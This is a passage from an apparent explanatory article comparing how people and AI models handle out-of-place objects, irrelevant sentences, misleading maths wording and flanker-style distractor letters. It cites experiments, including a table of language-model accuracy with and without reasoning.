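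The argument requires people to notice that something is wrong and then correct the mistake by looking again. There is reasonable evidence that they can spot an odd object quickly. In a second experiment by Biederman and colleagues, 48 people glimpsed a scene for 150 milliseconds and judged whether an object was wrong for it. They caught 88% of the odd objects and wrongly flagged about 10% of the normal ones. However, noticing a hydrant in a strange place is different from noticing that one has misread the picture. These people also knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear. The observers who missed the gorilla had no such warning. Only one person who first reported nothing unusual mentioned the intruder when asked more specific questions.

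People look more at things that are out of place. In a study by Loftus and Mackworth that Boyce describes, people viewed each scene for four seconds, and some scenes contained an unlikely object, such as an octopus on a farm. They looked at the unlikely objects sooner, more often and for longer. In a study by Friedman, the first look at an unlikely object lasted about 650 milliseconds, compared with 300 for an expected one.

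Biederman and colleagues argue that most of that extra time reflects interest rather than error correction, since people can identify objects from much shorter glimpses when they know where to look. In one test they cite, people detected 90% of objects from a 100-millisecond view after a dot had marked the place. Friedman found that people remembered unlikely objects well at the expense of other things in the picture. This is a non-local effect, but on memory rather than on what people can see at the time.

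None of these experiments tests all of Tsotsos's argument. A direct test would ask people for an answer after one glimpse and then offer them a second. If he is right, they should take the second glimpse mainly when their first answer was wrong, and it should usually correct the error.

### Irrelevant words and letters

Jia and Liang's reading test allows the most direct comparison, because people and models answered the same questions. When one randomly chosen sentence was added, the four systems lost about ten times as many points as people did. When only the worst result from several added sentences counted, the systems lost about three times as many, but that scoring also counts people's ordinary mistakes. The systems date from 2017, and today's models would probably do much better.

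For maths problems, the evidence about people is less direct. In 1995 Mary Hegarty, Richard Mayer and Christopher Monk compared good and poor solvers on problems where a keyword suggests the wrong operation. For example, if milk costs $2 at one shop, and this is 30 cents less than at another, finding the second price requires addition, although "less" suggests subtraction. Eye tracking showed that poor solvers looked back more often at the numbers and keywords, while good solvers seemed to build a picture of the situation.

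The poor solvers' method resembles subtracting five kiwis because five were smaller. But Hegarty and colleagues studied misleading wording, not irrelevant facts, so we can't tell from their results how many people would make the kiwi mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores on their NoOp problems, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown.

Newer evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the flanker test, which psychologists have used since 1974. The person or model must respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the rest. For example, X and C might be assigned one response, and B and V another. The outer letters then match the correct response in "X X C X X" and the wrong one in "B B C B B".

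People usually get the conflicting rows right but take longer over them. de Langis and colleagues cite accuracies of 93% to 96% from earlier studies. The six ordinary open models they tested scored only about 40% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also compared two models with and without written reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Matching rows | Conflicting rows |
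|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 97.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7 | 63.8 |
| The same Qwen model with reasoning | 99.4 | 98.5 |

With reasoning, the models did about as well as people, but they wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens for a decision that takes a person less than half a second. People have to respond quickly in this test, while the models had no time limit, so their scores don't show that they are as good as people at ignoring distractions.

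Distraction may not fully explain the low scores when the models answer without reasoning, either. A model that cannot find the middle of a row will still do well on the matching rows, where any letter gives the right response, and badly on the conflicting ones. Rows such as "K K C K K", where K has no assigned response, would show whether the models could find the middle letter.

### Which failures people share

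A standard image classifier or detector processes a picture only once, so it is fairer to compare it with a person's first glimpse than with a long look. At a glance, people, like detectors, often miss objects in the wrong setting and sometimes give one object the features of another. The clearest difference is that the elephant disrupted detectors' reading of neighbouring objects at some positions, whereas Biederman and colleagues' odd objects had no measurable effect on how people perceived the objects around them.

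Irrelevant or conflicting text also affects people, but more mildly. People take longer to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue, though they rarely get it wrong. This is a human counterpart to CLIP calling the labelled apple an iPod. People also lost a little accuracy on Jia and Liang's questions. Reasoning models had much less trouble than ordinary ones with the conflicting letters, but a second look doesn't always help models. The vision-language model that Kang and colleagues trained to return to the picture lost almost as much accuracy to an irrelevant icon as it did before that training.

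Adversarial patches and glitch tokens are more likely to affect only models. The smallest patches depend on a particular network's weights and can fail when moved by a single pixel. A person would see just a small coloured square. " SolidGoldMagikarp" disrupts only a model that receives it as one barely trained token. A person who has never seen the name can still copy it letter by letter.
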